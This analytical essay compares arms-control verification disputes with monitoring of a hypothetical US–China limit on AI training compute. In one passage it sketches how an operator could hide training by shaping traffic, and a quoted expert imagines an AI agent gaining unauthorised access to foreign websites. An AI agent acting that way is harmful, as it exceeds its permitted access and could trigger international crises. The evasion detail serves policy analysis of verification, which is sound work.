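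The dispute over Soviet yields was mostly about measurement, and measurement settled it. No comparable evidence was available in the disputes about purpose, most of which faded or continued.

Eight disputes are too few to support a general law, and they are famous partly because they went badly. The quarrel over the SA-5 radar, which ended with a clearer rule, attracted much less attention. The table also omits agreements that governments never signed because they expected this kind of doubt.

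### From doubt to accusation

Officials interpret unclear evidence in light of what they already believe about a rival. A 1985 study from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states tend to use evidence "to reinforce existing attitudes rather than to challenge them". American officials, for example, treated high yield estimates for Soviet tests as a sign of cheating, but not similar estimates for their own. Suspicion is sometimes justified, as it was when officials distrusted the Soviet explanation of Krasnoyarsk.

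A government also gives up much less by accusing a rival than by leaving a treaty, because leaving frees the rival from the treaty's limits too. The accuser keeps those limits in place and gains a bargaining point, as the Soviet Union did when it answered complaints about Krasnoyarsk by raising Thule.

New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes how officials who want to preserve or reach an agreement may be tempted to learn less about a violation than they could, because clear knowledge would force them to respond. A lack of accusations is therefore weak evidence that everyone is complying.

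### Leaving the INF Treaty: Russia or China?

A pretext is a reason a government gives for a decision it made for other reasons. One way to test for a pretext is to ask whether the government would have left the agreement without the disputed evidence, and whether it would have left because of that evidence alone.

Two administrations raised the 9M729 with Moscow over more than five years before the United States left the treaty. This is the best evidence that Russia's conduct caused the American exit, because a government that only wanted an excuse could have left much earlier. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and its NATO allies supported the American finding of a violation, though some were very reluctant to lose the treaty.

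There is also good evidence that concern about China contributed to the American withdrawal. In 2011, two years before Washington raised the 9M729 with Moscow, John Bolton argued in a newspaper article that the United States should bring other countries into the treaty or leave it. He became President Trump's national security adviser in 2018. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told senators that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China were a party. In October 2018 Trump mentioned Russia and China when he announced his decision to withdraw. The day after the treaty ended, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put intermediate-range missiles in Asia.

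The Obama administration made the same charge against Russia and stayed in the treaty, which suggests that the violation alone was not enough to cause withdrawal. However, the two administrations faced different facts, because Russia had deployed the missile by late 2018. Concern about China alone was also not enough, since American officials had expressed it for years while the United States stayed in the treaty. Most likely, concern about China made leaving attractive and the Russian violation made it politically possible.

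Ambiguity played a smaller part in the American decision to withdraw than it did in the public argument. By 2018 American intelligence agencies seemed to have little doubt left about the missile. The ambiguity mattered earlier, when the rules on test flights gave Russia cover to develop the missile, and it mattered to outsiders, who could not check the American claim.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty: no accusation needed

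When the United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, it did not accuse Russia of a violation. It said it needed to develop, test and deploy defences against other states and groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and against states that were developing long-range missiles.

Unclear rules in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty delayed some American missile defence work. In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed tests in which a ship's radar would have tracked missiles, because they might have violated the treaty. The problem was the old argument over what counted as testing "in an ABM mode". But officials who hoped to leave the treaty also had an incentive to publicise the tests it was preventing.

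The American wish to build missile defences explains the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty much better than unclear testing rules do. A 1999 American law had made it national policy to deploy a defence of the whole country as soon as the technology allowed. Article I of the treaty clearly banned such a defence, and clarifying the testing rules would not have changed that. Workers broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska two days after the withdrawal took effect.

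*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes the ABM Treaty's earlier success to its serving three purposes: disarmament, stability, and advantage over the other side. The treaty may have survived the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar because enough Americans still valued it for at least one of these purposes. By 2001 the Bush administration thought the treaty mainly restricted the United States, so it could justify leaving without citing ambiguous evidence of a violation.

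Similarly, the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. These two exits suggest that good evidence of compliance cannot preserve an agreement that one party no longer wants.

North Korea is the best evidence that ambiguity can help cause a withdrawal, although there it was the accused government that withdrew. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two sites that might hold waste from the separation, and North Korea refused, calling them military. The request could have resolved the doubt, but it helped to set off a crisis, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have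 taken effect, and announced its departure again in 2003 after an American accusation about uranium enrichment.

### Why access that reassures also exposes

A government that isn't cheating may also refuse inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one that could secretly arm and one that wants to prevent it. Arming takes resources and may fail. If the second state catches the first one arming, the deal collapses and both return to an arms race or a war.

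A deal can hold only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the model's small discount for time, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt if it fails. S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, which is the most a cheater could lose. G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating and the right side is the expected profit. Successful arming is assumed to become visible, so λ appears on both sides.

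Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 5, G is 20 and k is 0.5, in invented units. Cheating is not worthwhile if τ is at least about 0.22. If the weapons work looks so much like civilian work that τ is only 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.95 and the expected gain is 1.5, so the state will cheat. The other state will foresee this and refuse the deal unless it gets better monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. States can sometimes meet it with satellites and spies. Otherwise they need inspectors, who may expose the host's secrets. The security requirement is the maximum access the host can safely allow. If inspectors need to visit ten bases a year to be confident, but the host would feel endangered by more than six visits, no deal is possible even if both governments want one.

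#### Iraq's refusals

Their most striking case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites connected with his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting him. Inspectors could hardly investigate how Iraq hid its weapons programmes without also learning how Saddam was protected, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

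Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons. The suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had hidden weapons work before. But an innocent but frightened government would also have refused, so the refusals were much weaker evidence of guilt than the officials supposed.

#### How the INF negotiators reached a deal

The INF Treaty shows how narrower inspections can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American policymakers decided they could not accept their own proposal once they realised it would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. A later proposal gave inspectors continuing access to only one production facility, where a sensor could detect a banned missile leaving without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

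Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections, concluding that their military opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This change fits the model less neatly because it depended on the leaders' judgement as well as on inspection technology.

The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, which is a serious simplification where permitted and forbidden work look alike. Coe and Vaynman say in a footnote that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, but that a deal gets harder to sustain as the rate rises, because even an honest state may be punished.

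### Three inspections or seven

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) that states agree on monitoring when the important players at home and abroad want an agreement and think its drawbacks are tolerable. Players who do not want arms control can make the technical difficulties worse to block it. What counts as adequate verification is therefore partly a political choice, although the instruments limit what anyone can reasonably claim.

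In 1963, negotiators working on a ban on all nuclear tests came close to agreeing on a number of inspections. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, said that Washington had reduced its demand from between twelve and twenty inspections a year to between eight and ten. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. He seemed to think an American negotiator had mentioned a figure between two and four, but the negotiator denied having done so.

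By April the gap was between seven and three. In a joint letter, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

#### What the numbers meant

Technical evidence mattered, but governments could not derive either number from it. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962), Western instruments could detect about 125 shallow tremors a year inside the Soviet Union. A proposed international network would detect about 1,000, because it would pick up weaker ones. Better instruments would have given governments more tremors to explain, although they would also have helped identify some of them. According to an earlier CIA paper, *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, unidentified tremors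 might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year.

Suppose analysts could explain all but 20 tremors a year, one of those 20 was a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of reaching the test, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. If five of the 20 were tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 60 per cent with three inspections and 92 per cent with seven. The choice between three and seven therefore made a real difference to the chance of reaching a test, but seismology could not establish what chance of being caught would deter Khrushchev, or how much a single undetected test would matter.

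Each government also had reasons to distrust the other's figure. Khrushchev told Kennedy that inspections were not really necessary and that he was offering a few only to get an agreement. In January 1963 a Soviet negotiator argued that the old American quota "had no foundation" because Washington had halved it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. That argument wasn't entirely fair, because a government can lower its demand when detection improves or when it wants a compromise. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that members of Kennedy's administration also disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

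Even agreeing on the number of inspections would not have settled the dispute. According to a United Nations record of the Geneva talks, the American offer of seven depended on particular arrangements for carrying them out. The Soviet government wanted to agree on the number first and the procedures later, whereas the American and British governments wanted to settle most of the procedures first. The treaty that the three governments signed that August did not cover underground tests.

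#### Would better monitoring have satisfied the critics?

Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics is so troublesome only because states refuse the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks, whereas Gallagher argues that some opponents would ask for more whatever the monitors could do. One way to compare these explanations is to see whether opposition declined when monitoring improved.

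A 1973 Senate speech in the Congressional Record supports Gallagher. The speaker complained that the American position on inspections had not changed since 1963, despite enormous advances in seismology. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test negotiations, likewise argues that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties and then treated them as a fatal flaw.

But in 1990, after negotiators had added on-site measurement, the Senate unanimously approved the treaty limiting yields to 150 kilotons. This supports Coe and Vaynman, though relations with Moscow had also greatly improved by then. Both explanations are probably right about different opponents, since some senators wanted better evidence and others wanted to keep testing.

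### A duty to declare large training runs

The same two problems would affect an agreement on AI. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies both theories to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each government would have to declare in advance any training run that would use more than a set amount of compute on covered chips. Such a run would be lawful if its government declared it and let the other side monitor it.

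Companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of their chip use. A jointly run secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for limited access if something looked wrong. This agreement is much less ambitious than a ban on frontier training because it would let development continue, while giving each side warning of what the other was doing.

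Daley assumes that both governments want this warning. They might if neither expected a small lead to last, since each could then avoid emergency preparations against a surprise. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join an agreement, and better monitoring could not change that.

#### How the feedback loop works

A data centre that trains AI models for sale may also serve intelligence agencies or the armed forces. To check whether a training run stayed below the limit, monitors might want records of chip numbers, network connections, traffic and workloads. Those records could also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, what its bottlenecks are, and how its best laboratory organises its work.

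Suppose Beijing agrees to report chip use every week, then worries that the reports reveal when its laboratories start important runs, and switches to yearly totals. American analysts can no longer rule out a short undeclared run, and a senator who always disliked the agreement calls it unverifiable. Washington asks for network records to reassure the Senate, and Beijing sees this as an even greater espionage risk. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but together they make the agreement harder to keep. Chinese monitoring of American data centres could produce the same sequence.

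Daley thinks AI would make this loop faster. An AI system that can detect a hidden run in incomplete data can also combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers. Governments also have to worry about what future systems could learn from records they hand over today. Developers may also find ways to spread a run across several firms or get the same capability from less compute, which would make the old monitoring less adequate.

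In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both how much access monitors need and how much the inspected state can safely give. A deal becomes harder only if the second falls faster than the first. Daley shows that this could happen but not that it will, and nobody has measured either effect for a real agreement on AI.

In Iraq, American demands and Iraqi resistance reinforced each other for years. In the INF negotiations, by contrast, the United States reduced its demands once it considered having to accept the same inspections itself. The same concern would probably limit American demands in an agreement with China, because American companies would be unhappy about giving Chinese monitors the records that American officials wanted from China. Narrower inspections limit espionage but leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents could still use against the agreement.

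### Forty false alarms a year

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 computing sites and requires a check of each one every quarter. All the figures here are invented. Each check of an honest site has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, perhaps because an operator kept poor records or because ordinary inference looked like training. During the year, one site commits a violation that lasts one quarter, and a check has a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

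The monitors carry out 4,000 checks a year. About 40 of them raise false alarms, and the real violation adds 0.9 alarms on average. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.9 / 40.9, or about 2 per cent. An official who hears that the test is "99 per cent accurate" might easily conclude that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real. For even half of the alarms to be real, the monitors would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,400.

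The share of alarms that are real also depends on how much cheating there is, which nobody knows in advance. With ten such violations a year, about 18 per cent of alarms would be real. With fifty, about 53 per cent would be. Two officials who began with different beliefs about the rival could therefore look at the same alarm and reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetical mistake.

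The yearly total would be some evidence against the more extreme belief. Fifty violations should produce about 84 alarms, so a total near 40 would make that much cheating very unlikely. But both governments would have to accept the 1 per cent false-alarm rate. A suspicious official could say that the real rate was much lower, so most of the 40 alarms were genuine.

#### Using an alarm to accuse

A government that wanted an alarm would almost certainly get one within a quarter, because with 1,000 checks and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of no false alarms is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The government could also choose the most damaging alarm. With so many sites, there is about a 45 per cent chance each year that at least one honest site will trigger two or more false alarms, and an accuser could call that site a repeat offender.

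Suppose the site belongs to a Chinese company that also does military work. Washington correctly announces that the agreement's monitors have flagged it, and demands the full training records. If Beijing refuses, it looks guilty, as Iraq did. If it agrees, it may give away military secrets to disprove an accusation that was probably false. American companies would trigger false alarms too, and Beijing could make the same demand of them.

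#### Using an alarm to leave

A government could find it easier to leave an agreement than to prove a violation, because the usual withdrawal clause does not require proof of one. It could publicly cite the suspected violation even if its real reason for leaving was that a third country outside the agreement was catching up, much as China's missiles made leaving the INF Treaty more attractive.

The government might also sincerely believe the alarm. If it thought an undeclared run could give its rival a lasting lead, even a 2 per cent chance of such a run might seem too high, especially if the investigation would take longer than the run. The rival would see it preparing to leave without being sure why, and might start its own emergency programme.

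False alarms would also protect a real cheater. When the monitors caught its site, it could blame bad records or a faulty sensor, as the honest sites had done. Officials who had investigated dozens of innocent operators that year might well believe it, since about 44 of every 45 alarms would be false.

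## Ways to settle disputes over compute use in an AI agreement

Any limit on AI training would depend heavily on the United States and China, and in 2026 their governments began to discuss AI again. At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

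The two governments have not published a definition of an "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's description would cover an agent that broke into a government website without damaging anything, but Chan's might not, and neither would cover a secret training run.

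Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

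Earlier that day, Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes the phrase as "robust regulation". The difference matters because an agreement with China alone could easily count as robust regulation but might not count as globalist.

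The Trump administration had already taken this position with the G20, a group of large economies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that it would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026), and Trump and Xi are due to meet there. Neither the US nor China appears to have announced a further step on AI by 4 December.

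None of this limits training. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The remedies below therefore assume a hypothetical agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and permits inference.

### Declaring workloads in advance

Operators could declare large workloads before starting them, giving the type of work, the chips, the dates and the expected compute. Monitors would then compare what they observe with the declaration instead of guessing at the workload's purpose. An accuser would also have less to prove, because a large undeclared run would be a violation whatever its purpose.

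A drawback of declarations is that they reveal an operator's plans. The operator could reveal less by publishing only a broad category and filing a hash of the full declaration. If monitors raised an alert, the operator would disclose the full declaration, and the monitors could check it against the hash to confirm that the operator had not rewritten it.

The main objection to declaring training runs in advance is that research plans change. Suppose a laboratory declares a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and finds that the model is still improving at the end. If the laboratory can easily amend the declaration, the original commits it to little. If amendments take weeks, it has to leave expensive chips idle or break the rules. A reasonable compromise might allow quick amendments that keep the run below the limit and none that take it above.

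### Agreed statements on borderline uses

The parties could prevent some disputes by agreeing in advance how the limit applies to ambiguous cases. For example, they could agree that all training of one model and its descendants within any 12 months counts as a single run. The company in the earlier example, which retrained an old model every month, would then reach 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP after eleven months and would know that it had to skip the twelfth.

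This rule would sometimes catch harmless updates. A developer could also evade it by training a new model on the old one's answers and claiming that the new one was not a descendant. The parties would have to write another statement to cover this, and perhaps another after that. Graybeal warned about the ABM Treaty that specific limits help the other side design around them, and this applies strongly to software, which engineers can redesign quickly. A general ban on circumvention would help if the parties kept it alongside the specific statements.

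Negotiators would first have to settle basic vocabulary. Triolo expected them to use the first talks to seek agreed definitions of terms such as "frontier model", according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The White House announced in September that the two sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry still used "AI" in its statement. This difference seems harmless, but a similar one in the definition of training would not be.

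### Joint tests on known workloads

Engineers from both countries could run known training and inference jobs on the same chips and record how often each monitoring method gave the wrong answer. The governments would then have agreed error rates before anyone made an accusation. Daley suggests agreeing on the threats to test against, disclosing who funds the work, having independent groups repeat it, and publishing the uncertainty in the results. Where details of a test might help someone cheat, a panel trusted by both countries could keep the methods secret and release only the conclusions.

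Rare errors take a lot of testing to measure. If a method raises no false alarms in n tests on honest workloads, its false-alarm rate is below 3/n with about 95 per cent confidence. About 300 clean tests would support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, the rate had to be about 1 in 4,400 for half the alarms to be real. Showing that would take about 13,000 clean tests. At 72 chips for an hour each, those tests would use some 950,000 chip-hours, more than a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

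One explosion in the 1988 joint nuclear experiment improved the interpretation of years of earlier records, because the rock at Shagan River stayed the same. AI developers change their software every few months, so engineers would have to repeat their tests of compute use, which would make the tests much more expensive than the 1988 experiment. Even then, a cheater could use a disguise that nobody had tested.

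Joint testing can begin before any treaty exists. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with exercises that each country runs separately. Some Chinese experts may be receptive. One, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" but favoured joint or parallel exercises and talks on terminology.

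### A standing technical commission

A permanent joint commission could receive alerts, run the tests and draft agreed statements. Its staff would already know the instruments and each other when a dispute began.

The first US–China government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, show what can happen without such a body. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. The channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of who staffed it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A commission with its own budget and career staff would be less likely to lapse by accident.

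A commission would need engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, and each side would suspect that some of the other's staff were spies. A body made up of two governments can also deadlock, though separating measurement from judgement could reduce this problem. Engineers from both countries would sign a record of the measurements, and the governments could still disagree about whether they showed a violation. Washington also opposes new AI institutions, although a commission that only took measurements might attract less hostility than one that wrote rules.

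### Scheduled revision of thresholds

If algorithms keep improving, a fixed compute limit gets weaker every year. The parties could agree in advance to lower it on set dates, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. Suppose they cut the limit threefold each year, or 27-fold over three years. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, an eightfold cut would have been enough, and the limit would end up 3.4 times stricter than intended. If algorithms improved fourfold a year, the limit would be 2.4 times too loose.

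The parties could instead measure progress at each review, for example by finding out how much compute it now takes to reach a fixed test score. This would be more accurate but would give them more to argue about. If the old limit stays in force when they disagree, either government can block a cut. If the scheduled cut takes effect automatically, the only remedy for a government that sincerely thinks it unnecessary is to withdraw. Making small cuts automatic and requiring agreement for larger ones would reduce both problems.

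Regular reviews would also give opponents regular chances to reopen the whole agreement, but leaving the compute limit unchanged would be worse. Daley treats training compute as a warning indicator rather than a measure of what a model can do, so the reviews would have to consider what to measure as well as where to set the limit.

### Challenge inspections

If records and remote checks can't resolve an alert, inspectors may have to visit the site. Under managed access, the host can cover sensitive equipment, and inspectors may take only agreed measurements. Each visit still interrupts the operator's work and risks exposing sensitive information.

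A government could abuse a right to inspect by demanding visits to the sites it most wanted to spy on, so the parties might set a quota. The quota would be much more useful if cheaper remote checks ruled out most false alarms first. Suppose each country had seven visits a year, the number Washington proposed in 1963 to check for nuclear tests. If its monitors raised 40 false alarms and detected one real violation, seven visits chosen at random would have a 17 per cent chance of reaching the violation. If remote checks first cleared 32 of the false alarms, the chance would rise to 78 per cent.

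Inspectors might also arrive too late. A large cluster could pass the limit within days, and the operator could then copy the model anywhere. As Daley points out, detection after that point provides information but no warning. Requiring the operator to preserve its records as soon as it receives an alert would help inspectors work out what happened, but would not stop the run.

### Responses short of withdrawal

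A government that can choose only between complaining and leaving the agreement will probably overreact or do nothing. The parties could agree on steps in between, starting with an explanation and extra checks. A country might lose some of its permitted compute for serious or repeated violations. Daley's examples of such responses are enhanced inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access. Iran corrected its small excesses of heavy water by shipping the surplus abroad, without any argument about motive.

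However, mild penalties may make cheating worthwhile. In the Coe and Vaynman example, if a failed attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being detected and detection ends the deal, the expected penalty for cheating is 2.75 units and the expected gain is 1.5. If the penalty for a detected failure were only 2 units, the expected penalty would fall to 1.4, less than the expected gain. Light responses are therefore suitable for errors that could not have produced a forbidden model, and the parties should say in advance how large such errors can be.

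Another drawback of trade penalties is that Beijing could hardly tell whether a new restriction was a penalty under the AI agreement or another move in the trade dispute. Washington tightened its chip export rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Penalties that affect only monitored compute would be easier to interpret.

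### Filterability

Most of these remedies require the inspected side to hand over information, which again raises the risk of espionage. Daley argues that the monitoring should be filterable. Its designers should make it possible to separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, and the inspected government should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore any secrets they see would not be enough.

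Under the imaginary agreement, the evidence of compliance is the answer to one question, whether a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP. Answers to many such questions could reveal the run's total compute. If monitors could choose a new threshold each time, each answer could halve the range of possible totals, and ten answers could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often monitors could ask them.

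There is some evidence that filtering can work for narrow questions. According to Daley, recent research has measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks. A zero-knowledge proof can also limit what one exchange reveals, under stated assumptions. But nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could limit leakage against a hostile state, and Daley says this "remains conjecture".

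The case for filterability is still good, because engineers can measure how much information a particular device leaks when someone queries it repeatedly. A government could then refuse one device for a stated reason without having to reject all monitoring.

### One dispute, from alert to finding

Suppose a Chinese company has declared a data centre inference-only. Its chips work in groups of 72. Taps on the cables between groups record the size, timing and direction of each transfer, along with a hash of its contents, and raise an alert if traffic exceeds one megabyte per second. One evening, traffic among ten groups reaches 33 gigabytes per second and stays there for six hours. Training can produce this much traffic, but ordinary text inference does not.

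The technical commission sends the alert to both governments at the same time and tells the company to preserve its records. It then calculates the worst case. Ten groups have 720 chips, so six hours of use is 4,320 chip-hours, enough for about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP of training at the assumed speed, or less than 1 per cent of the limit. The same chips would need 32 days to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the commission has time to investigate if the traffic continues, provided no other site is contributing.

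The company says it has installed new serving software that uses one group to process users' messages and another to generate the answers, so the model's working record of each conversation has to move between them. The figures are plausible. If a model with 80 layers keeps about 4,000 bytes per layer for each token, a 10,000-token message creates a record of roughly 3.3 gigabytes. Ten such messages a second would account for the traffic.

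The timing and direction of the transfers are a first test of this explanation. Gradients travel in both directions, usually at regular intervals, while conversation records mostly travel one way, from the chips that read to the chips that write, in volumes that rise and fall with the number of users. The taps recorded one-way traffic that fell after midnight. This supports the company's explanation, although a determined cheater could have shaped its traffic to look the same.

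The commission therefore picks 300 requests at random from the six hours and has the sealed facility rerun them. If 5 per cent of the records were false, and recomputation exposed every false record in the sample, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 5 million. Two of the 300 results don't match the records. Joint tests have shown that honest operators get a mismatch about once in 200 checks, so an honest operator would have two or more in 300 about 44 per cent of the time.

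The sample shows that the recorded work was real, but the chips might also have done unrecorded work. The commission estimates from the speed of the reruns that the recorded requests account for 96 per cent of the chip-hours. The remaining 173 chip-hours could have provided at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP of training, about a three-thousandth of the limit.

The commission reports no evidence of training and gives the upper bound. It also records a minor breach because the company changed its software without updating its declaration. The company corrects the declaration and accepts extra random checks for six months. The governments agree on a statement about conversation records, so that the next operator to install such software doesn't trigger the same dispute.

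The finding would not rule out that the company had saved the answers and trained another model on them somewhere else. An American official who already distrusted China could leak the alert on the first evening, before anyone had worked out how little training it could represent. The commission could limit the damage by attaching its worst-case estimate to every alert.

A refusal to cooperate would not have proved the company's guilt, just as Iraq's refusals did not prove Iraq's. The commission could have asked the company to disconnect the cables between groups until it answered. Each group could still have served users, perhaps less efficiently, but the groups could no longer have trained a model together. This response would have worked whether or not the company was guilty.

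### Capping chips or clusters instead

A simpler agreement could cap the number of chips in each country, or the number connected in one cluster, and let the owners use them as they liked. Monitors would only have to count chips, as inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges, instead of judging what the chips were doing.

The case for such a cap is strong. It would cover reinforcement learning, distillation and AI agents doing research without anyone having to define them. Inspectors would learn how much hardware a country had but little about how its laboratories worked. The company in the example would not have had to explain its traffic. At the assumed speed, an isolated cluster of 100 chips would need 231 days to pass 10^24 FLOP, giving other governments months to notice.

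The main objection to a national cap on compute is that it could restrict ordinary users. Suppose a service has 100 million users, each drawing 200,000 tokens a day, much of it in long chains of reasoning. If a chip produces 10,000 tokens a second, the service needs about 23,000 chips even if demand is perfectly steady. Those chips could perform more than 10^24 FLOP in one day if someone connected them for training. A cap that left room for popular AI services would therefore do little to prevent training at this scale. Iran's nuclear deal had the same difficulty with reactor fuel.

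A cap on cluster size avoids much of this problem, because the 23,000 chips could serve users in 230 separate clusters. But monitors would have to confirm that the clusters stayed separate, and better methods of training over slow links would weaken the cap. Chips also get faster, so the parties would need to measure clusters by computing capacity and revise the cap, as with a training threshold.

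American export controls already limit which chips China can buy. According to Bessent, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence is the H200. The rules that Washington tightened in November also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent chips. A cap that counted only the chips inside each country would miss those rented abroad. To include them, monitors would need to know who the customers were.

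Neither government has an obvious reason to accept a cap. An equal cap would require the United States to give up a lead in chips that Bessent wants to keep, and a cap based on current holdings would make that lead permanent while China is trying to build its own chips. A rule on use would at least let both sides keep building data centres.

The best arrangement is probably a mixture of chip limits at most sites and workload checks at the rest. In the earlier example, monitors checked 1,000 sites every quarter and got about 40 false alarms a year. If 900 of those sites kept to isolated clusters of 100 chips or fewer, monitors could count their chips and check their cables. They would judge workloads only at the other 100 sites, which would bring the false alarms down to about four a year. The commission could investigate four cases thoroughly but might be overwhelmed by 40.
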